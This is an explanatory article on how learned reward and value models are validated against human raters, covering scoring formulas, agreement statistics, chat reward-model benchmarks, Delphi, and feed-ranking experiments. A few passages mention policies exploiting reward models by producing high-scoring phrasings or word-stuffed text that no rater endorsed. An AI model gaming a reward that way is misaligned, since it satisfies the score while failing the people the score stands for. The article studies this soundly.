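# Validating learned reward and value models against human raters

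## What is a learned reward or value model, and what does validating it mean?

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a number to an AI system's output, such as an answer in a chat. Developers treat the number as an estimate of how highly people would rate the output, and they train other AI systems to produce outputs that score well. *Value model* is a broader term for any learned function that scores states of the world or outcomes by how highly people would rate them. It might score whether a moral choice is acceptable, how well someone's life is going, whether a robot moved considerately, or which posts should appear at the top of a social media feed. Validating a reward or value model means gathering evidence that its scores measure what their users think they measure. Developers and researchers usually do this by asking human raters to compare or score outputs and checking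 whether the model agrees with them. Much of the difficulty is in working out what that agreement shows.

### From one comparison to a score

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a close friend has stopped replying to messages, and asks what to do. Answer A suggests sending one more short message and then waiting a few weeks. Answer B has three warm paragraphs about how painful the silence must be, but no advice. A rater reads both and finds A moderately better.

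In HelpSteer3, a public set of 40,000 comparisons, a rater's opinion of two responses is recorded as a score from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), according to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a language model from the chip maker NVIDIA. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response the rater preferred, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Meta used the strength in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing little further gain.

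The reward model is usually itself a language model. Engineers take a model that generates text and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the question and answer into one number. To fit that number to raters' choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that choices reflect those strengths with some noise:

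P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Suppose that before training the model scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.5. The gap is −0.2, so the formula gives a 45 per cent chance that a rater picks A. The rater picked A, so the training step raises A's score relative to B's. Training tries to reduce a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.80. After many thousands of comparisons, the scores might be 1.4 and 0.2. That gap of 1.2 gives a probability of 77 per cent and lowers the penalty to 0.26. A gap of 3 would give a probability of about 95 per cent.

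The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves every predicted choice the same, so a score of 1.4 is not "good" in itself and a score of 0 is not neutral. Since raters compare answers to the same question, the training data also don't establish how scores for different questions compare. If the best answer about the silent friend gets 1.4 and the best answer about a tax form gets 3, that does not necessarily mean people would think more highly of the tax answer. The formula also does not distinguish between 77 per cent as a description of one hesitant rater and as a description of a crowd in which 23 people in 100 firmly want B.

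Some newer reward models write an assessment before scoring. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) is given a conversation and two candidate answers, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, then scores both for helpfulness and ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several works for the claim that these generative reward models handle unfamiliar cases better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder for a system in training to exploit. Lambert is less positive, noting that they tend to score below ordinary reward models on tests. The disagreement may be partly because Lambert's remark also covers general-purpose language models that have only been prompted to act as judges, whereas NVIDIA trained its judge on human comparisons, including HelpSteer3.

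Developers use a reward model's scores to train an AI system, called the *policy*. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters rank outputs, developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output, a reward model learns from the result, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but they depend just as much on the human labels.

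A value model is different from a *value function* in reinforcement learning, despite the similar name. A value function estimates how much reward a policy will collect from a given point onward, such as halfway through an answer, and engineers train it on rewards that the policy actually earned. They can check a value function by comparing its estimates with the reward the policy later collects, whereas they have to check a value model against people's judgements.

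### Where reward models are still in use

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others. *Verifiable rewards* suit mathematics and code, where a program can check an answer against a known solution. *Rubrics* divide quality into explicit criteria, which a language model checks and combines into a score. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes preference-based reward models as broadly applicable but opaque and dependent on many human labels, and verifiable rewards as reliable but limited to outcomes that a machine can check.

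Developers therefore combine verifiable rewards with learned reward models. The recipe in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) makes reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards the main stage, followed by a separate RLHF stage to improve instruction following, robustness and interaction quality. NVIDIA's technical report on Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026), a larger model, lists the generative reward model used for its RLHF among the released files. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, observed that reward models play a smaller part wherever a known answer exists. They are still used where no program can check the response, such as advice about a friend who has gone quiet.

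Rubrics and written principles still depend on human judgement, because somebody chooses the criteria and a language model has to apply them roughly as people would. *Open Rubric System* (2026) presents a rubric method as a replacement for reward models that output a single score, but supports it partly by showing agreement with human preferences. The method averages 89.4 on four reward-model benchmarks, 5.1 points above the strongest open single-score model. In Constitutional AI, where a language model applies principles that people have written, Coyne finds that the choice of principles reflects the designers' preferences. Both methods therefore also raise the question of whether the resulting score matches what people value.

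### The chain from values to behaviour

A score can represent a rater's values only if several steps work. The rater's values guide her judgment on the day, the interface records that judgment as a label, the model learns to score answers from such labels, and training uses that score to shape a policy's behaviour. Any of these steps can fail. The rater may care most about honesty between friends but, tired at the end of a shift, reward the answer that sounds kindest. The interface may force her to choose between two answers that she finds equally poor. The model may fit her labels by learning that she tended to choose the shorter answer. Training may then push the policy towards phrasings that score high and that no rater ever saw.

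Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers have put enormous effort into the later links and mostly taken the early ones for granted. They consider the standard reading of a label reasonable if raters share an understanding of the quality in question, hold lasting views, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. They accept that many comparisons with a plain difference in quality meet these conditions, but they are much less confident about harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where a rater may form a view only while answering.

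Three terms from the theory of measurement mark off parts of the chain:

- *Reliability* is how far repeated measurements agree: two raters on the same pair, one rater on two occasions, or two questions that ought to do the same job. It tests whether the judgement holds still and whether the label records it consistently.
- *Construct validity* is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its *construct*, the quality that it claims to capture, such as helpfulness. It concerns the whole stretch from values to score.
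- *Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts a later result that matters. For a reward model that result is the quality of the trained policy, so this is a test of the last link.

A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If a rater who wants actionable advice and one who wants emotional support choose different answers, and each makes the same choice again a month later, their "helpful" labels would be consistent over time but would measure different things.

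The usual benchmark for a reward model measures how often the model gives the higher score to the answer that a rater chose, using comparisons it did not see in training. High accuracy is good evidence that the model reproduces labels of that kind, but researchers need other data to find out whether the labels express anybody's values and whether a policy trained on the scores will behave well. Accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores. A lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 3, although the Bradley-Terry formula gives the higher-scored answer about a 50% chance of being preferred in the first case and about 95% in the second. Gehrmann suspects that this neglect of *calibration*, the match between the size of a score and what it should imply, helps to explain why benchmark results for reward models do not reliably predict how well policies trained with those models perform.

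### What the raters are there to do

A model's agreement with raters indicates success only if they are the right people to agree with, which depends on why the developer asked them. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under *extension*, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. The OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They screened candidate raters partly by agreement with the team's own rankings, using 75 per cent agreement as a soft threshold.

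Raters who supply *evidence* report on something the designers want to find out. This may be a fact, such as whether a stated dose of medicine is correct, or a community's attitudes, such as whether people find it offensive when a chatbot repeats the swear words in a popular song. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant in this category because the company mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter the workers by agreement.

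When raters have *authority*, they decide, and their choice gives the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not they have detected a right answer. The raters serve as a "mini-legislature" drawn at random from the public or chosen to represent it. One of Coyne's examples is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The result is a matter of fact, but a policy of refusing to state it raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

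The same data mean different things under each role. Suppose 100 people compare the two answers about the silent friend and 60 choose A.

| Role of the raters | Who should rate | What the 60–40 split means | Test that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | If the designers prefer A, 40 errors | Match with the designers' own labels; agreement among raters |
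| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Some support for A | Agreement among raters, as a sign that they converge on the fact |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The finding itself: about 60 per cent favour A | Match between the predicted share and the real one |
| Authority | A random, representative group | A wins the vote, and nobody made a mistake | Fair selection and counting; designers who abide by the result |

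High agreement is a sensible goal for a company that wants raters to apply its own policy, because an answer that departs from the policy is an error. If a company instead gives raters the authority to decide what is good, removing dissenters to raise agreement excludes some of the people whose judgment it chose to rely on. When the aim is to learn a community's views, the Bradley-Terry formula also gives the correct difference between two responses' scores. If 60 percent of people prefer response A and 40 percent prefer response B, A's score should be about 0.41 higher. A model that scored A 3 points higher would rank the responses correctly but greatly overstate the share of people who prefer A.

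Coyne calls mixing extension and authority flatly inconsistent, and he finds many milder confusions in published practice. InstructGPT's raters were told to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not whether to judge harm by company policy, community standards or their own views. He suggests that such vague wording may partly explain why raters so often disagree. This is a conjecture based on what developers wrote about their methods, and he lists the effect of instructions on raters as a subject for experiments. He proposes annotating each quality separately, for instance using the designers' taste to judge tone and knowledgeable raters to judge accuracy. This would take more computing power, and he concedes that somebody would still have to decide how much each quality counts.

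It is also hard for raters to qualify for the authority role. Nobody elected them, and only the designers consented to the raters' decisions, so on Coyne's account the raters' authority depends on how the designers sampled them. Crowdworkers chosen because they were available don't have that authority, however closely a reward model fits their choices.

Even there, one part of reliability still matters: each rater's consistency with their own votes. Two raters with authority may never agree, even if both are doing their job. But if a rater's vote flips when the two answers swap places on the screen, that rater has given the designers no decision to follow.

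## How closely do reward models for chat assistants agree with human raters?

On one popular test from 2024, the best automatic judges picked the answer that a real user preferred about two-thirds of the time. On another from the same year, good reward models scored above 90 per cent. People quote both figures as a reward model's "accuracy", but the two tests define a correct answer differently. People also use "agreement" to refer to several different statistics.

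### Four measures of agreement

The usual benchmark figure is *pairwise accuracy*, which is how often the model ranks two answers in the same order as the rater. Random guessing scores 50 per cent. Some tests instead offer four answers, one of them correct, so guessing scores 25 per cent.

*Chance-corrected agreement* puts such results on one scale. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

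Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. An accuracy of 70 per cent gives a kappa of 0.4 on a test with two answers to choose from and 0.6 on a test with four. The correction matters most when one label is rare. Suppose a model and a rater each mark 10 per cent of answers as harmful, and their labels match on 91 per cent of all answers. If each had marked the same share at random, their labels would still have matched 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.5.

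*Rank correlation* compares two orderings of the same items. Spearman's coefficient is the correlation between the items' ranks. Kendall's takes every possible pair of items and subtracts the share that the two orderings place in opposite order from the share that they place in the same order. Both run from −1 to 1, and both can mislead when the items are answers to different questions. In this invented example, raters and a model score two answers to each of four questions out of 10:

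| Question | Raters: answer A | Raters: answer B | Model: answer A | Model: answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to boil an egg | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| How to fill in a tax form | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| What to do about a silent friend | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| How to plan a funeral | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If raters prefer answer A to answer B on each of four questions and the reward model always scores B higher, pairwise accuracy is zero. Spearman's coefficient across the eight answers can still be 0.90 if the model has learned which questions tend to get good answers. A policy in training can change its answer but not the user's question, so only the model's ranking of answers to the same question can guide it, and in this example that ranking is always wrong.

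*Calibration* is how well the size of the score gap predicts how often raters choose the higher-scored answer. Across all the pairs where a calibrated model gives that answer a 77 per cent chance, raters choose it 77 per cent of the time. A common summary is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the rater's choice, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 77 per cent scores about 0.05 if the rater chooses that answer and 0.59 if not, and a model that always predicts 50 per cent scores 0.25. None of the headline scores for the test sets below measure calibration on individual votes.

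### Where the "correct" answers come from

Lambert and colleagues released the first RewardBench in 2024. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, in four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), many pairs came from earlier chatbot tests, with labels that the builders checked by hand. Others pair working code with buggy code, or a proper refusal with an answer that should have been a refusal. The builders therefore mostly knew the right answer from how they had made the pair. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), the builders of a related test, RM-Bench, went further. They planted an error in a strong model's answer and polished the style of a weaker model's answer, so that a reward model does well only if it rewards substance over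 style.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, June 2025) is the successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them unpublished questions that real people had typed to chatbots, which lowers the risk that a reward model was trained on them. In five of the six categories, the model must pick the one correct answer out of four. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Ties is the category closest to a calibration test, because a model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

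None of the six categories rests on a fresh vote about which answer people like better. Malik and colleagues avoided such votes on purpose, because they consider preferences a subjective thing to hold models to. The builders used language models, programs and their own checks instead:

| Category | How the builders settled the correct answer | Best score, mid-2025 | Model with that score |
|---|---|---|---|
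| Factuality | Two language models judged accuracy separately and had to agree | 87.2 | LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B) |
| Precise instruction following | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Mathematics | Majority vote among models' answers, then a manual check | 89.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Safety | GPT-4o applied written criteria, then a manual check | 96.9 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B v0.2 |
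| Focus | A language model altered the prompt, which produced off-topic wrong answers | 98.4 | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Ties | The builders wrote the questions by hand, with AI help | 90.6 | LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) |

A high score on Factuality therefore means that a reward model matches the labels two other AI models agreed on. The benchmark's builders only spot-checked those labels. For Focus, they checked the method but not every item.

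Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a test set that Frick and colleagues released in October 2024, contains the most direct measure of agreement with people. It draws on Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for one. The human-preference part of PPE has 16,038 of these votes from 6,120 people, covering answers from 20 chatbots in more than 121 languages. The "correct" answer is the one the visitor voted for, and the accuracy figure leaves out votes for a tie. Before sampling, the team removed conversations that an automatic filter flagged as potentially harmful, so PPE provides little evidence about whether reward models agree with people on harm.

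A second part of PPE uses questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics and programming, instead of votes. It tests whether the reward model prefers correct answers to incorrect ones. The reasoning is that an expert would always choose the correct answer, but Frick and colleagues concede that correctness and human preference do not necessarily match.

### What the scores show

In 2024, the highest agreement with the human votes in PPE was 68.6 per cent, from an ensemble of general-purpose language models acting as judges. The best dedicated reward model, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.6 per cent. The top score varied little with the kind of question, from 68–70 per cent for hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following and code to 74 per cent for mathematics. Agreement was lowest on votes where the user had preferred the shorter answer, at 63 per cent for the best model and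 about 53 per cent for GPT-4o.

Frick and colleagues included a "naive verbosity" baseline that favours the longer answer. It matched 59.8 per cent of votes, beating five of the 13 dedicated reward models. With chance at 50 per cent, that is a kappa of roughly 0.2. Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model of the time, reached 0.33, less than twice the kappa of a rule that ignores what the answers say.

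These are no longer the top scores. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects benchmark results reported elsewhere, lists a variant of Skywork-Reward-V2 at 79.8 per cent on PPE's votes. Frick and colleagues warned that their test data might leak into training data and proposed collecting fresh votes from time to time. The jump from 67 to 80 per cent would be a good reason to do that now.

It is hard to tell from PPE alone how much of the remaining gap is due to model error, because raters also disagree with one another. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63 per cent on Anthropic's 2022 preference data. *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, a test with both images and text, avoids this problem by keeping only pairs on which experts strongly agree. People score above 90 per cent on it, while top judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reach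 66 to 75 per cent, so on this test, at least, model error accounts for most of the shortfall.

Skywork-Reward-V2 has the highest average in the published RewardBench 2 table, at 84.1. Safety and Focus look close to solved, but 14 of the 21 models in the table score below 50 per cent on precise instruction following. One item in that category asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four answers explain the word's Greek origin competently, but only one ends every sentence with an emoji. To pick that answer, a reward model has to check a small condition throughout the text, but it probably learned from comparisons decided by general quality. This weakness may be the easiest for developers to work around, since a short program can check for the emoji.

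Scores on mathematics differ by type of model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge, scores 89.8, while the best dedicated reward model in the table scores 77.6. These results predate the models of 2026, and the general-purpose judges in particular have probably improved since. Wizwand lists an average of 86.5 for the Skywork variant. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which covers 188 models, still marks the benchmark as not saturated. Averages from different papers may not be comparable. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties and sets aside 100 cases from each of the other categories to develop its method.

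The same reward model can score very differently on different tests. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 93.8 on the first RewardBench, according to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026). It scores 75.8 on RewardBench 2 and 56.6 on PPE's human votes, which is below the length baseline. Part of the drop between the two RewardBench versions comes from the format, because the first pairs the correct answer with one wrong answer and the second with three. A model that wins 93.8 per cent of its comparisons with one wrong answer would beat three about 83 per cent of the time if the comparisons were independent. The rest of the drop presumably comes from harder material, and perhaps from developers having tuned their models to the older test. Malik and colleagues suspect such tuning because scores on the two versions correlate less closely for other developers' models than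 for the ones they trained themselves.

The same Skywork model provides a real example of what the invented table above shows. When Frick and colleagues used its scores to rank the 20 chatbots, Spearman's coefficient with the users' ranking was 0.95, higher than Athene-RM-70B's 0.93. Each chatbot appears in about 1,600 comparisons, so errors average out and even a weak tendency to agree with users produces a reliable ranking. The model's Brier score of 0.07 also looks excellent, but it too concerns the ranking of chatbots rather than individual votes. The model is therefore useful for finding out which chatbots people like, but counting words is a better way to predict which of two answers a person will choose.

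Malik and colleagues, however, found that the tests agree quite well about which models are better. Across 17 reward models they had trained, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.97 with the first RewardBench and at 0.89 with PPE's human votes. But they had picked those 17 to cover a wide range of scores, which tends to raise correlations. A benchmark can separate good reward models from poor ones in such a group and still mislead a developer choosing among the top few. A higher score also doesn't guarantee better training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that the more accurate kind of judge often trained the worse policy.

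### Predicting what one person wants

PPE pools the votes of thousands of people, so a model can score well on it by learning what is popular. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to test whether reward models can tell what a particular user wants. They took 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society from an existing dataset that lists what the user would want each answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote two answers to each question, one that followed the user's list and one that avoided it.

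Five annotators scored all the answers from 1 to 5. On fit with the user's list, the chosen answers averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. Both kinds scored well on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so Ma and colleagues conclude that they differ essentially in personal fit. But the rejected answers scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on every general measure, so a model could make some correct choices from general quality alone.

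Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers, scored highest, with 72.4 per cent for arts, 75.9 for lifestyle and 75.5 for society. GPT-5.1 scored between 65 and 71. Reward models built for personalisation scored lower, at 49 to 68 per cent, but the test puts them at a disadvantage because some of them learn from several questions per user and this dataset has only one.

These numbers mainly measure how well a general-purpose score serves particular people, and even the best model seems to fail them about a quarter of the time. They don't measure how accurately reward models predict an individual's choices, because the user never voted on either answer. By default, the models did not see the user's profile, since ordinary reward models aren't trained to use one and adding it made them less accurate. Without information about the user, a model can only rely on what people in general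 like. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance results to overlap between personal wishes and general preferences. The results don't show how well a model could predict one person's votes after studying that person's earlier votes.

### An older field with the same problem

Researchers in translation and summarisation were checking automatic scores, which they call *evaluation metrics*, against human judgement long before RLHF. Gehrmann argues that a metric and a reward model are much the same thing, a function that estimates a text's quality, though metrics are used to monitor systems and reward models to train them. In his view, the two fields have had little contact and have given different names to the same methods and encountered the same problems.

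Gehrmann's history begins in the 2010s, when researchers trained translation and summarisation systems to score well on metrics that counted the words an output shared with a reference text. The systems learned to produce clumsy sentences full of the right words. Metrics that compared meanings greatly reduced this problem, and researchers began to check metrics against human judgements before using them as rewards. They tested BLEURT this way in 2020, for instance, and only afterwards tried it as a reward. RLHF for chat assistants grew out of a different line of work, on games and robots. Gehrmann points out that the InstructGPT paper cites none of the earlier research on training text generators with rewards, and does not evaluate its reward model. Reward-model researchers then ran into the same problems of spurious correlations and exploitable scores, and built their own benchmarks to study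 them.

To measure how separate the two fields are, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025. Less than 10 per cent of all citations were from one field to the other, while almost 40 per cent of the citations in reward-model papers were to other reward-model papers. The percentages are rough because he sorted papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts, but the gap is large.

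Two small experiments test whether the neglect does harm. In the first, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022, on the hard part of a multilingual reward-model benchmark, where the task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. CometKiwi is tiny by current standards, but it scored 86 per cent on translations from English into Chinese, against 80 for GPT-4o. From English into German it scored 68, against 61 for GPT-4o and 69 for Aya Expanse, the other strong model in the comparison. On translations into English it did much worse, scoring 59 per cent against GPT-4o's 71 from German and 77 from Chinese. These results are good evidence that the benchmark's builders should have included a translation metric as a baseline, but they don't show that metrics are better in general.

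The second experiment used people's judgements of whether a summary is supported by its source article. A metric trained for this task had a correlation of 0.59 with the human labels, while the best general-purpose model, from a group that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached about 0.50. Those two models agreed with each other on 89 per cent of summaries, while human raters agreed on only 73 per cent, which suggests that the models have tendencies in common that people don't share. But the metric was trained on the same kind of data as the test used, and Gehrmann acknowledges that quirks in the labels may have lowered the other models' scores. He also cites another group's finding that general-purpose judges outperformed dedicated metrics in a similar setting.

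Gehrmann does not want the fields to merge completely. Metrics usually have a narrow, standard definition, so that two organisations can compare their results. A reward model for a chat assistant also has to reflect its developer's policies, for example on what the assistant should refuse, so he questions the use of general benchmarks for reward models. In one RewardBench 2 item, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct answer is a refusal. A company that would rather give the instructions, with advice on hygiene, should want its reward model to get that item wrong.

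## How closely do models of moral choices, well-being and social outcomes agree with human raters?

Researchers have also trained models to score things other than chat answers: whether an action is wrong, how pleasant a video is to watch, how much a post stirs up hostility between political parties, and how far a robot got with its task. Published figures for agreement with people range from 93 per cent to a rank correlation of 0.42. These figures can't be used to rank the models because each model had to match a different kind of human answer.

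### Moral judgement: Delphi

Delphi is a language model that judges everyday actions. For example, it answers that "helping a friend spread fake news" is bad. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) described it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They trained it on 1.7 million judgements from four existing datasets. The judgements came from crowdworkers, who were mostly educated, white and living in the United States. According to the first Delphi paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the team used these judgements unchanged.

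On situations held back from training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' label 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4 and 60.2 per cent for the older GPT-3. Much of that gap may come from Delphi's training on how these particular labels are used. GPT-3 rose to 82.8 per cent once its prompt included some examples, and Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after training on only 0.1 per cent of the data, or about 1,700 judgements. The underlying language model probably already contained most of the relevant knowledge, and the examples probably taught it the crowd's conventions, because 1,700 short verdicts seem too few to teach a model right and wrong.

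The test situations also came from the same four datasets as the training data, whereas visitors to the website could type anything. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated it acceptable to spend $15, $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, and unacceptable only at $15 billion. Visitors also got it to make racist and sexist statements, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. People went looking for these failures, so these examples don't measure how often Delphi went wrong, but they suggest that the 92.8 per cent figure holds only for familiar kinds of situation.

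A more basic objection would apply even if a model matched human raters perfectly. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the first Delphi paper, grants for the sake of argument that the labels are a diverse and representative sample, which might make them useful for *descriptive* ethics, the study of what people think is right. But it argues that a model that produces moral judgements "cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms". For example, someone who asks whether she may skip her sister's wedding and reads "it's rude" has received advice, whatever the designers intended.

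Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi predicts the judgements of particular people, and that they published the data without necessarily endorsing it. They compare their method to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements of many cases and look for the patterns behind them. They accept that a model trained this way will pick up the crowd's prejudices. Rawls later held that principles of justice and common judgements should correct each other, and Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi covers only the part that starts from judgements. They still see an advantage in this approach, because learning from many people's examples leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing rules would.

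This is a fair answer if the 92.8 per cent is only a finding about a group of Americans. But the same article treats the lower scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 as evidence of a limited "moral sense" and concludes that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. That conclusion follows only if the crowdworkers' moral judgments were right.

### Well-being: how a video makes people feel

Video sites often recommend whatever keeps people watching, which can include material that makes them envious or angry. In *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), Mazeika, Tang and colleagues wanted a model that could predict how a video would make viewers feel. They hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to watch silent clips of about 14 seconds.

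For the first dataset, an average of 13 raters watched each of 61,046 clips. They picked the emotions that the clip evoked most strongly from a list of 27 and rated the intensity of each. The team kept the full spread of answers, so the model had to learn the disagreement between viewers too. The accuracy measure is more lenient, and counts a model as right if its top emotion is among the three strongest in the raters' answers. The best model was right for 68.9 per cent of clips, against 11.1 per cent for random guessing and 35.7 per cent for answering "amusement" every time.

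The second dataset covers well-being. Raters saw two clips and said which was more pleasant, and the model learned a score for each clip from these choices, using the same formula as a reward model. The best version ordered 86.7 per cent of pairs correctly. It ordered 44.6 per cent of lists of three or four clips entirely correctly, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance.

However, these pairs were easy. Nine raters judged each pair in the dataset, and the team kept a pair only if at least eight of them agreed. On such pairs, a randomly chosen rater sides with the majority at least 89 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the model did. The test doesn't show how the model would do on clips that divide viewers, such as political ones.

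Mazeika and colleagues also checked the two sets of human answers against each other. A simple formula that used all 27 emotion ratings predicted which clip raters would find more pleasant 89.6 per cent of the time. With ratings of joy alone, accuracy fell to 51 per cent, no better than chance. The 89.6 per cent figure is good evidence that the pleasantness labels record something consistent about viewers' reactions, but calling that well-being requires a further assumption. The team draws on philosophers such as Henry Sidgwick, who tied well-being to pleasant experience, yet a viewer may be glad to have watched an upsetting film about a war.

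The team warned that its raters might not represent other cultures and discouraged using the data in products. Video models have improved a great deal since 2022 and would probably score higher today, but their scores would still apply only to pairs on which nearly everyone agreed.

### Social media: from a survey to a feed

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, started from an existing political science scale that measures anti-democratic attitudes in eight parts, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and distrust of people in general. What they call a *societal objective function* turns such a scale into scoring instructions for a language model, whose scores can then help rank a social media feed.

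The scale was designed for questioning people, so the team first adapted it to posts. Two of the researchers wrote rules for judging how far a post would promote each of the eight attitudes in its readers. They then rated 405 political Facebook posts from 1 to 3 on each attitude, giving each post a total between 8 and 24. Their agreement was high, at 0.895 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Since they had written the rules themselves, this shows that two trained people can apply the rules consistently, but not that the public would read the posts the same way.

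GPT-4 then received the same rules. On 200 posts that the team had not used to refine the instructions, GPT-4's totals had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the researchers' totals, and an alpha of 0.78. The individual parts varied much more:

| Part of the scale | Krippendorff's alpha | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| Support for partisan violence | 0.73 | 90.0% |
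| Biased evaluation of politicised facts | 0.51 | 56.0% |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 0.32 | 97.5% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | −0.09 | 72.5% |

The researchers gave about 99 per cent of posts the lowest rating, 1, on the last two parts in the table, so a program that always answered 1 would have matched them more often than GPT-4 did. Across all eight parts, GPT-4 matched the researchers' rating 81.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 79.2 per cent for always answering 1. Jia and colleagues point out that the rare attitudes add little to the total, so GPT-4's mistakes on them barely change the ranking. For the same reason, the total mostly reflects other things, such as hostility towards the other party, and only slightly reflects support for undemocratic acts, which its name might suggest it measures.

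The team also tested the effect of using the scores in a feed. In the first experiment, which used the researchers' own ratings, 1,380 American partisans each saw one of several versions of a mock feed, or no feed, and then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100. Animosity was about 5 points lower among people whose feed moved high-scoring posts to the bottom than among people whose feed put the most popular posts first. In a second experiment, with 558 people, the reduction was 5.5 points with GPT-4's scores and 5.9 with the researchers', so replacing the human raters made little difference.

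However, a chronological feed did as well in the first experiment, and people who saw no feed reported the least animosity. The scores may therefore have helped mainly by undoing the harm of ranking by popularity. None of the feeds changed people's support for undemocratic practices.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports a ten-day experiment on the real X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Its preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which counted how many of the eight attitudes each political post expressed and flagged posts with at least four. After three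 days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some people and added flagged posts for others. Two control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

| | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure, against the control group | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 degrees (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |
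| Warmth, asked within the feed | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 points | +5.13 points |

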